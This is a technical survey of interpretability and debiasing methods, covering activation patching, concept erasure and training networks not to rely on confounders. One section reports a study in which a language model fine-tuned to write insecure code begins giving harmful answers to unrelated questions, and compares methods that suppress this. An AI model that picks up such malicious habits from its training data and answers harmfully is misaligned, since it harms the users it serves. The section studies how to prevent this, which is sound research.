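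The star ratings show how much each aspect matters to human readers, so we can compare its effect on them with its effect on a model. The table gives the average change in stars when an aspect goes from negative to positive, for people and for a classifier based on the language model BERT.

| Aspect | Human rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
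| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

The two sets of effects are well aligned for food and noise, but the model responds about 45% more strongly to service than people do. Abraham and colleagues nonetheless describe the effects as well aligned. A model can rate most reviews correctly and still give one aspect, such as service, too much weight.

The benchmark's main purpose is to test explanation methods. Each method predicts how the model's output will change if one aspect of a particular review changes, and the prediction is checked against the model's output on the edited review. The baseline finds another real review with the aspect labels that the edited one would have, and uses the model's output for that review to make its prediction. Only two of the six other methods came first or tied for first on any of three error measures. The baseline had an advantage over methods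 such as TCAV because it used the direction of the change and the labels of the other aspects. It also depends on having a complete list of aspects, since matching on four aspects cannot correct for a fifth that nobody labelled.

In 2022, Abraham and colleagues wrote that generating such edits automatically was still difficult. By 2026, Klein could use a language model to write the edits for three of four settings. Image editors that follow written instructions can now remove a ruler or replace a background, whereas Goyal and colleagues had to train a generator for each dataset. Checking that an edit changed nothing else is now harder than making the edit. Klein had to check this even for the edits that people wrote.

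### Copying activations

An input edit can show that the output depends on a feature, but not where in the network the information travels. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests a particular layer or direction:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as a mole photo with a rim, and store a layer's activations.
2. Run it on a base input, such as the same photo without the rim.
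3. Replace some or all of the base activations with the stored ones and let the network finish.
4. Compare the output with the normal output for the base input.

To copy only the part along a direction v of length 1, one replaces the base activations with

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such a direction. The user proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow and picks one of its variables, such as "rim present". For each pair of inputs, the algorithm gives the output expected if that variable had its source value and everything else stayed as in the base. DAS then adjusts v, without changing the network's weights, to maximize the probability of this output after patching. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the patched network gives the expected output.

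### The subspace illusion

A successful patch does not prove that the network normally uses the direction. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 or −1 depending on a feature, but no later layer uses it. The second determines the output but is 0 for every input, so the output is always 0 and the network doesn't use the feature.

Suppose a source input has activations (1, 0), a base input has (−1, 0), and the direction is v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections on v are 0.71 and −0.71. Patching along v adds their difference, 1.41, times v to the base activations, which gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1, as if the network relied on the feature. Patching either activation alone, or both together, leaves the output at 0.

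In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe an interpretability illusion in which a direction combines an activation that varies without affecting the output with one that could affect the output but never varies. They looked for this pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", which should continue with "Anna". To predict the correct name, the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second.

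They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in two places. One was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a processing step inside a layer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributed little to the task. The other was the residual stream, a running total that each step adds its output to and later steps read from. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer preferred either name.

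| Patched part | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its unread part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |
| Unread part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 14% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the direction had a much larger effect than all the activations together, but removing the part of the direction that later steps cannot read eliminated most of that effect. Such parts are easy to find in the MLP because it has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later steps. In the residual stream, removing the part not read by the three components known to use the signal made little difference.

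Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is good evidence that we can infer little about what the model has learned from the existence of such a direction. They recommend patching the residual stream, because signals between steps have to pass through it.

### The dispute over the evidence

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had helped develop. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so a correct direction can also have a component that doesn't affect them.

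Their example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. For an input x, its three activations are x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second plus the third. The third activation carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should be a correct direction. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector to patch from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test rejects a correct direction.

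This result depends on the vector's length. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, brings the output to the full 5, but the illusory direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then also passes the test. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection that it is unreliable.

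They also consider the GPT-2 result weak, because patching the MLP direction flipped only 4% of answers. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring this loss of preference, arguing that three components with such an effect could together flip the answer. That is a fair reason to study small effects, but it doesn't show that this MLP contributes one in normal use. The two teams agree on the residual stream, where a direction found by Wu and colleagues flipped 70% of answers.

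### Comparing a direction with the whole layer

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain how patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching all the activations that contain it. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole when the rest of the change moves the output the opposite way. In the example with two activations, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the output by 1 and patching along the perpendicular direction, (1, −1)/√2, lowers it by 1, so the total effect is 0.

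In six small language models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the model's whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Both methods were applied at the same layer and the same part of the sentence. In one movie review, patching the whole state at a verb moved the answer 9% as far as swapping the entire review, while patching the DAS direction moved it 86% as far.

The main cause was the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess effect disappeared. This result also casts doubt on a published ranking of methods on the CausalGym benchmark, where DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state.

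They recommend reporting a direction's effect as a ratio to that of the whole state. If the whole state has no effect, the direction's effect is not evidence that the network uses that state. This check takes little compute and catches the false positive in the two-activation example. It requires inputs that differ only in the feature, since patching the whole state also copies every other difference. It also tests the size of the direction's effect, not what the direction represents. In the toy network with three activations, the illusory direction passes the check because it has exactly the same effect as the whole layer.

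Another warning sign is a patched state that no input produces, such as (0, 1) in the first example. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily patching creates such states. If a class's activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle. They found unusual states after patching with DAS, differences of means and sparse autoencoders. These states are harmless if later layers ignore what is unusual about them, but they can activate pathways that are normally idle. Adding a penalty for unusual states to DAS training reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy.

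*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, flags patched activations that lie more than 2 units from the average of ordinary activations, after adjusting for how the activations vary together. But with 100 normally distributed activations, ordinary states lie about 10 units from the average, so users should set the threshold from unpatched states. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) instead chooses subspaces that vary independently of each other. That would rule out the illusory direction in the two-activation example, because a state's projection on that direction always equals its projection on the perpendicular direction.

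A more flexible search increases the risk of false positives. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear map in DAS with nonlinear ones. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with repeated names, using language models with random weights. They also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. Running the same search on an untrained network is therefore a useful control.

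Patching one place in the network can produce a false negative when the network carries the same information in several places. In the movie review, two words differed between the versions, and patching either one at an early layer moved the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer. The effect can disappear if other components compensate for the patched one. Patching all positions in a layer together reveals such cases because, when the sentences are equal in length, it must reproduce the full effect of swapping the input.

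### Erasing a concept from a layer

Amnesic probing removes a concept from a layer and checks whether the network's answers change, without needing pairs of inputs. A common removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction of the classifier's weights from the activations, and repeats this with new classifiers.

Belrose and colleagues replaced this loop with a formula in *LEACE* (2023). LEACE stands for least-squares concept erasure. *MidSteer* (2026) summarises the problem it solves as finding the linear transformation f, with a constant shift allowed, that minimises

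E‖f(X) − X‖² subject to Cov(f(X), C) = 0

where X is the activations and C the concept. The activations move as little as possible on average, but no longer have any covariance with the concept. For a concept with two values, the general solution in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) simplifies to

f(x) = x − a·(w·(x − μ))

where μ is the mean activation, a is the concept's pattern and w is its filter, scaled so that w·a = 1. LEACE uses the filter to measure how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount along the pattern.

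The two-sensor example, with readings s + 2d and d, pattern (1, 0) and filter (1, −2), shows why both the pattern and the filter are needed. LEACE subtracts s from the first reading, which leaves only the interference, 2d and d. One round of INLP removes the filter's direction, which leaves 0.8s + 2d and 0.4s + d. Both readings still correlate with s at 0.37. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension, including the interference.

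Because LEACE subtracts along the pattern, it also removes whatever correlates with the concept. In the 1,000 auditing photos, the timestamp's pattern is (0.99, 1), where the first activation encodes the rim. Erasing the timestamp lowers the rim activation from 1 to 0.20 in photos with both marks and raises it from 0 to 0.19 in photos with neither. If the network's score depends only on the rim, the score will barely differ between these two groups, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the network relied on the timestamp. Fitting LEACE on photos where the two marks occur independently avoids this false positive, because the pattern is then (0, 1) and the rim activation stays the same.

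*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares LEACE with two alternatives. Like LEACE, SPLINCE removes all covariance with the concept, but it preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. RLACE trains an eraser against a linear model that learns to recover the concept.

Removing any part of a layer can harm a network, so a drop in accuracy means little without a control. Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace from which a probe could read distances in their bracket task and compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. When the subspaces had 2, 4 or 8 dimensions, removing the probe's subspace had almost no effect, while removing random ones lowered accuracy substantially. A network that relied on the probe's subspace should show the opposite result.

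An erasure gives a false negative if some of the information survives, either in a nonlinear form or in another part of the network. An activation can still help predict the concept after LEACE has made its average the same with and without the concept. Suppose the activation is always 0 without the concept, and with the concept it is −1 in 80% of cases and 4 in the other 20%. Both averages are 0, but treating lower values as a sign of the concept gives an AUROC of 0.8. Auditors should therefore train new probes after the erasure, including nonlinear probes and probes at later layers.

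### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure using completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the target concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other concepts. They used separate validation probes, trained on data in which the target and the other concept were unrelated.

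The experiments used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target concept was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the other concept was the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys". After a perfect erasure, the validation probe should give singular and plural a probability of 50% each for the subject. After a perfect swap from singular to plural, it should give plural a probability of 100%. In both cases, its prediction for the other noun should stay the same. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low.

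| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | swaps its value, using INLP's classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | swaps its value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

These results are for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength. Stronger interventions generally raised completeness but lowered selectivity. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear swaps were more reliable than AlterRep, and no method was reliable in every layer. The study did not test LEACE.

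An erasure completeness of 0.33 corresponds to a validation probe that still gives one answer a probability of about 83%. Unchanged answers from BERT after such an erasure would not be evidence that it doesn't use the subject's number. However, the figure may understate how much INLP removed. Canby and colleagues point out that English has no version of "boy" that is neither singular nor plural, so an erased state matches no real sentence. The validation probes were never trained on such states, so their predictions may have been wrong.

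BERT's original accuracy was 98.6%, but AlterRep made it choose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is strong evidence that the final layer's information about number affects the choice of verb form. But AlterRep's selectivity was 0.72, so the swap also changed the information about the other noun, which could account for part of the effect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to the larger model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own method reached perfect completeness, and higher reliability than AlterRep and two nonlinear methods on nearly all the grammar tests. Reports of such interventions should give both completeness and selectivity, because unchanged answers are evidence against reliance only if completeness is high, and changed answers are evidence for it only if selectivity is high.

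## Training a network not to rely on a confounder

After an intervention confirms that a network relies on the microscope rim, an engineer will want to train one that doesn't, but the training labels may not be enough. Suppose every melanoma photo in the training set has a rim, no other photo has one, and lesion shape also separates the two classes perfectly. Let shape and rim each be 1 for melanoma and 0 otherwise, and let the score be a × shape + b × rim. Any weights with a + b = 1 fit every label, so a network that uses only shape has the same training error as one that uses only the rim. They differ only on photos missing from the training set, such as a harmless mole with a rim, which gets a score of b. The usual preference for small weights leads to a = b = ½, so the network still relies on the rim.

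If a few photos break the pattern, the engineer can give them more weight. For example, if 95 melanoma photos have a rim and 5 don't, counting each of the 5 nineteen times gives the two groups equal weight. This method doesn't work if every melanoma photo has a rim.

Even then, someone has to know which feature is the confounder. *ZIN* (2022) illustrates this with images of the digits 0 and 1 in red or green. Suppose the images come from two equally large sources, and overall, shape matches the label in 75% of them and colour in 85%. Shape might match in 75% of images from both sources, while colour matches in 80% from one and 90% from the other. Alternatively, colour might match in 85% from both, while shape matches in 80% from one and 70% from the other. The pooled images look the same in either case, so no algorithm can determine from them alone which feature is stable. Knowing which source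 each image came from would make it possible to tell.

Every method therefore needs an assumption or information beyond the labels. H-SPLID and causal attention assume that irrelevant features vary independently of the label. Reliance penalties use examples with and without the confounder. SHIFT and concept ablation fine-tuning use someone's judgement about features inside the network.

### H-SPLID

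Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, divide a network's last representation into a salient part, which the classifier uses, and a non-salient part, which it doesn't. A mask gives each activation a number between 0 and 1, and the classifier receives the activation multiplied by that number. Training alternates between adjusting the network and updating the mask. Besides the classification error, it minimises four terms:

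- the squared distance of salient activations from their class average, which gathers each class into a cluster
- the squared distance of non-salient activations from the average over all images
- the statistical dependence between the image and the salient part, which removes detail that the classifier doesn't need
- the statistical dependence between the label and the non-salient part, which keeps class information out of it

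The two dependence terms use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also detects nonlinear relationships. The two clustering terms determine the mask. For an activation with total variance T and average variance W within the classes, the mask value is

β = λₙT / (λₛW + λₙT)

where λₛ and λₙ are the weights of the salient and non-salient clustering terms. Suppose λₛ is twice λₙ. An activation for lesion shape with T = 5 and W = 1 gets 5 / (2 + 5) = 0.71. One that is unrelated to the label, with T = W = 3, gets 3 / (6 + 3) = 0.33. After training, values above 0.5 count as salient, so the method keeps shape and drops the unrelated activation. But if a rim accompanies every melanoma and no other mole, its activation doesn't vary within a class. W is then 0 and the mask value is 1, the highest possible. The method sorts features by their link to the label, so it treats a background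 that predicts the label as relevant.

In the main demonstration, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the label is the left one. The researchers altered the right digit's pixels to cause as many errors as possible. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 96.86% to 31.76%, while that of a network trained with H-SPLID fell only from 97.14% to 87.46%. The non-salient part alone gave 8.57% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten digits. This is strong evidence that the method reduces dependence on an irrelevant feature. However, the right digit was unrelated to the label, so it was not a confounder.

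Miklautz and colleagues also made very slight changes to only the backgrounds of photographs of four kinds of animal. Under one standard attack, accuracy was 57.5% with H-SPLID, 34.4% with ordinary training and 43.0% with the best of six other methods. A stronger attack lowered these figures to 52.6%, 26.4% and 38.8%. Using only the clustering terms or only the dependence terms gave 43% to 44% under the weaker attack, so the method needs both. On skin photographs with artificial snow covering patches outside the lesion, accuracy was 69.5% with H-SPLID and 62.9% with ordinary training.

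Results are less clear for backgrounds that predict the class. On wildlife photographs, an ordinary network was right 78.3% of the time with typical backgrounds and 58.4% with unusual ones, a drop of 19.9 points. H-SPLID did better on both, at 80.3% and 60.6%, but its accuracy fell almost as much, by 19.7 points. On another benchmark, which replaces backgrounds with those of randomly chosen classes, H-SPLID reduced the drop from 22.8 points to 17.2. Miklautz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate a feature from a context that always accompanies it, and that doing so would require outside knowledge.

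### Causal attention on graphs

An earlier method makes a similar split in graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021) give the example of predicting whether a molecule causes mutations. The relevant part may be a nitrogen dioxide group, but a network can learn to use carbon rings instead if most mutagenic molecules in the training data contain them. Their method has four steps:

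1. Give each node and edge a score between 0 and 1 for how much of it belongs to the causal part. The rest goes to the trivial part.
2. Train the network to predict the label from the causal part.
3. Train it to give every class the same probability when it uses only the trivial part.
4. Add the causal part's representation to the trivial part's representation from a randomly chosen graph, and train the network to predict the first graph's label from the sum.

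The last step imitates a formula from causal inference called backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σₛ P(Y | C, s)·P(s)

Here Y is the label, C is the causal part, and s is a possible shortcut. The formula weights each shortcut by how common it is overall, rather than by how often it appears with C.

In a test with artificial graphs, a tree-shaped base accompanied 90% of the "house" shapes and 10% of the other three shapes in the training data. On unbiased test graphs, causal attention raised a standard network's accuracy from 86.0% to 93.3%. But it also raised accuracy from 90.9% to 95.1% when the training data had no bias, so over half of the 7-point gain may be largely unrelated to the shortcut. The correlation in these tests never exceeded 90%. If trees accompanied all the houses and nothing else, the network could identify the class from the tree alone, and step 3 would put the tree in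 the causal part.

*Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) found that causal attention beat ordinary training on only three of nine newer benchmark tasks. The paper proposes removing the least informative edges instead of picking out the causal ones, since most irrelevant edges are only weakly correlated with the label. It reports that this method outperforms earlier ones but leaves in some edges with strong misleading correlations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, apply a causal split to single nodes in graphs where neighbours often belong to different classes, such as phone networks in which fraudsters mostly call honest people.

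### Penalising dependence on a direction

Fel and colleagues study perfect confounding directly. They estimate the confounder's direction v in a layer and add a penalty for depending on it, so that training minimises

task error + λ·E[ν²]

where ν measures how strongly the score depends on the layer's component along v. In the simplest version, ν is the dot product of v with the score's gradient. For the score a × shape + b × rim, with v along the rim, the penalty is λb². When both features fit the labels perfectly, even a small penalty leads to a = 1 and b = 0.

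In practice the legitimate feature is usually noisier than the confounder, so the penalty has to outweigh the advantage of using the shortcut. Suppose the target has variance 1, the rim equals the target, and the shape reading equals the target plus independent noise of variance 1. Without a penalty, the best weights are 0 for shape and 1 for the rim. With λ = 1, both weights are 0.33. With λ = 10, they are 0.48 for shape and 0.05 for the rim, close to the weights of a model that uses only shape, which would be 0.5 and 0. The training error rises with λ because the penalty reduces the weight on a feature that does predict the training labels.

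For the main test, Fel and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds, a benchmark that places birds on land or water backgrounds. All 2,066 training images showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. They estimated the background direction as a difference of means, using 128 other images that showed each of 64 birds on both backgrounds. These images include the combinations missing from the training set, but the method doesn't use their class labels.

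They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. It was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties, depending on how they defined ν. These figures come from training every layer of DINOv2, a pretrained image network, with the penalty on its last layer. With the penalty on a middle layer, worst-group accuracy was between 85.9% and 93.8%.

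When the pretrained layers stayed fixed, the choice of direction mattered more than the definition of ν. The difference of means gave about 90%, compared with about 80% for the weights of a logistic probe trained on the same images. This fits the earlier distinction between patterns and filters.

A penalty on a fixed direction can also fail when the whole network is being trained, because the network can shift its information about the background to another direction and still use it. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction from the same image pairs every 100 training steps. A higher learning rate requires more frequent updates because the representation changes faster.

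### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

The Waterbirds experiment required someone to name the confounder and provide examples. Fel and colleagues partly automated this for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube clearly visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Of the 1,152 training images, half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither.

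The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a fixed pretrained network and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. They had a language model score each feature from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be a misleading cue, based on what the feature highlighted. Features scoring at least 8 included ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. They then ranked another 600 X-rays by how strongly these features responded, and used the differences between high- and low-ranked images to define a subspace of up to eight dimensions to penalise.

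Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data, which is still poor for a yes-or-no question. Several of the penalties matched or exceeded the balanced result, which is encouraging because nobody labelled drains to build the subspace. But drain labels were still needed to balance the 600 X-rays between images with and without drains, and to choose the settings on validation images. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

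### SHIFT

For language models, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rely on a person's judgement instead of examples of the confounder. Their method, Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), works on a finished classifier:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and estimate how much the classifier's accuracy on the training data would change if each feature were zero.
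2. Inspect the features with the largest effects, looking at the texts that activate them and the words they make more likely.
3. Set the features that seem irrelevant to the task to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data with those features still at zero.

The training set contained short biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The classifier used activations from the language model Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues found 67 influential features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

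| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then more training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT came close to 50% without any labelled biographies that broke the link between gender and profession. The extra training helped even though the data were still perfectly confounded, presumably because the classifier could no longer use most of the gender information. Removing individual neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose them.

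The person inspecting the features doesn't have to suspect gender beforehand, but must recognise it in them. This would be harder with an unfamiliar confounder, or with features that mix relevant and irrelevant information. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody can inspect what they missed.

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocks sparse features while training a hospital language model to predict deaths. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore did not come merely from having fewer features.

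### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a narrower task. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to stop a model from learning unwanted habits in the process. The user first chooses directions that represent the unwanted concept, either from principal components of the activations or from sparse autoencoder features. At each training step, the method removes the part of the activations h that lies along each direction v of length 1:

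h − (v·h)v

The model then cannot reduce its training error by using those directions.

In one test case, a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, attribute this to confounding. The instructions used to generate the training examples called for code by a malicious author, so every example contained both insecure code and traces of malice. They compare the published CAFT results with those of their own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model.

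| Method | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Insecure code on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Writing insecure code is the intended task in this experiment, so a high figure in the last column means the model learned it. The model scored 39.9% before fine-tuning. CAFT with principal components eliminated most of the harmful answers but lowered the task score by 9 points. The share of harmful answers excludes incoherent ones. When the researchers included them, the share was 59.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and still 0.0% with GRASP, but they had no such figure for CAFT.

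*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a less favourable test of CAFT. The researchers removed five directions during fine-tuning to prevent the biases that narrow training data leave in a model's activations. The biases shrank modestly but remained substantial in every model. CAFT's success therefore seems to depend on whether the chosen directions capture the unwanted concept.

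Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to removing a concept altogether, because the pretrained model may have legitimate uses for it. GRASP instead prevents fine-tuning from adding new reliance on the concept. It fine-tunes the model once in the usual way, finds the strongest single component of the change in each weight matrix, and discards the fine-tuned model. It starts again from the pretrained model and subtracts that component from every update.

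GRASP requires no labels, but it assumes that the confounder affects all training examples in a similar way and changes the weights more than any part of the real task does. This is more likely to hold for a varied task than for a simple one. If the network only had to learn one sign of melanoma, the strongest component might represent that sign, and GRASP would block it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the component before removing it.

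They also tried the same kind of subtraction with a direction estimated from labelled answers. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.6% after one pass through the training data to 3.3% after two. They attribute the increase to the model encoding the malicious manner along new directions, as happened with the background in Waterbirds.

### Whether the confounder stays encoded

A network can stop relying on a confounder while still encoding it. This can be preferable because an engineer can continue to monitor the confounder with a probe, and earlier layers can use it to correct other features, as they do with lighting. The methods differ in whether they preserve the encoding.

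| Method | What the user adds | Does the confounder stay encoded? | Tested with perfect confounding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-SPLID | an assumption that irrelevant features vary independently of the label | possibly, in the part the classifier ignores | no |
| Causal attention | the same assumption, for parts of a graph | possibly, in the trivial part | no |
| Reliance penalty | examples with and without the confounder | depends on the penalty | yes |
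| SHIFT | a person's judgement of each feature | mostly not, in the activations the classifier uses | yes |
| CAFT | directions for the unwanted concept | not along those directions during training | yes |
| GRASP | an assumption that the confounder dominates the weight changes | yes, as in the pretrained model | yes |

The entries for H-SPLID and causal attention are uncertain because neither training objective requires the unused part to retain any information. H-SPLID pulls non-salient activations towards a common average, which could erase some of that information.

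The effect of a reliance penalty depends on how ν measures dependence. If ν is the gradient along the direction, the network can satisfy the penalty by no longer using the background. In the Waterbirds experiment, the original direction could still detect the background almost perfectly after this training. If ν is the gradient multiplied by the activation along the direction, the network can also satisfy the penalty by no longer encoding the background along that direction. When the penalty was applied to the last layer, the original direction detected the background at close to chance level in the most accurate versions. Even deliberate erasure can be incomplete, since Fel and colleagues found that linear methods such as LEACE can leave nonlinear information behind.

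A probe therefore cannot show whether the training worked. Testing that requires cases that have the feature or the confounder but not both, such as melanomas without a rim and harmless moles with one. With enough of these cases, one could also train the network on them directly. In the biography test, training on balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, slightly better than SHIFT's 89.0%. The other methods are most useful when there are enough such cases for a test but too few for training.
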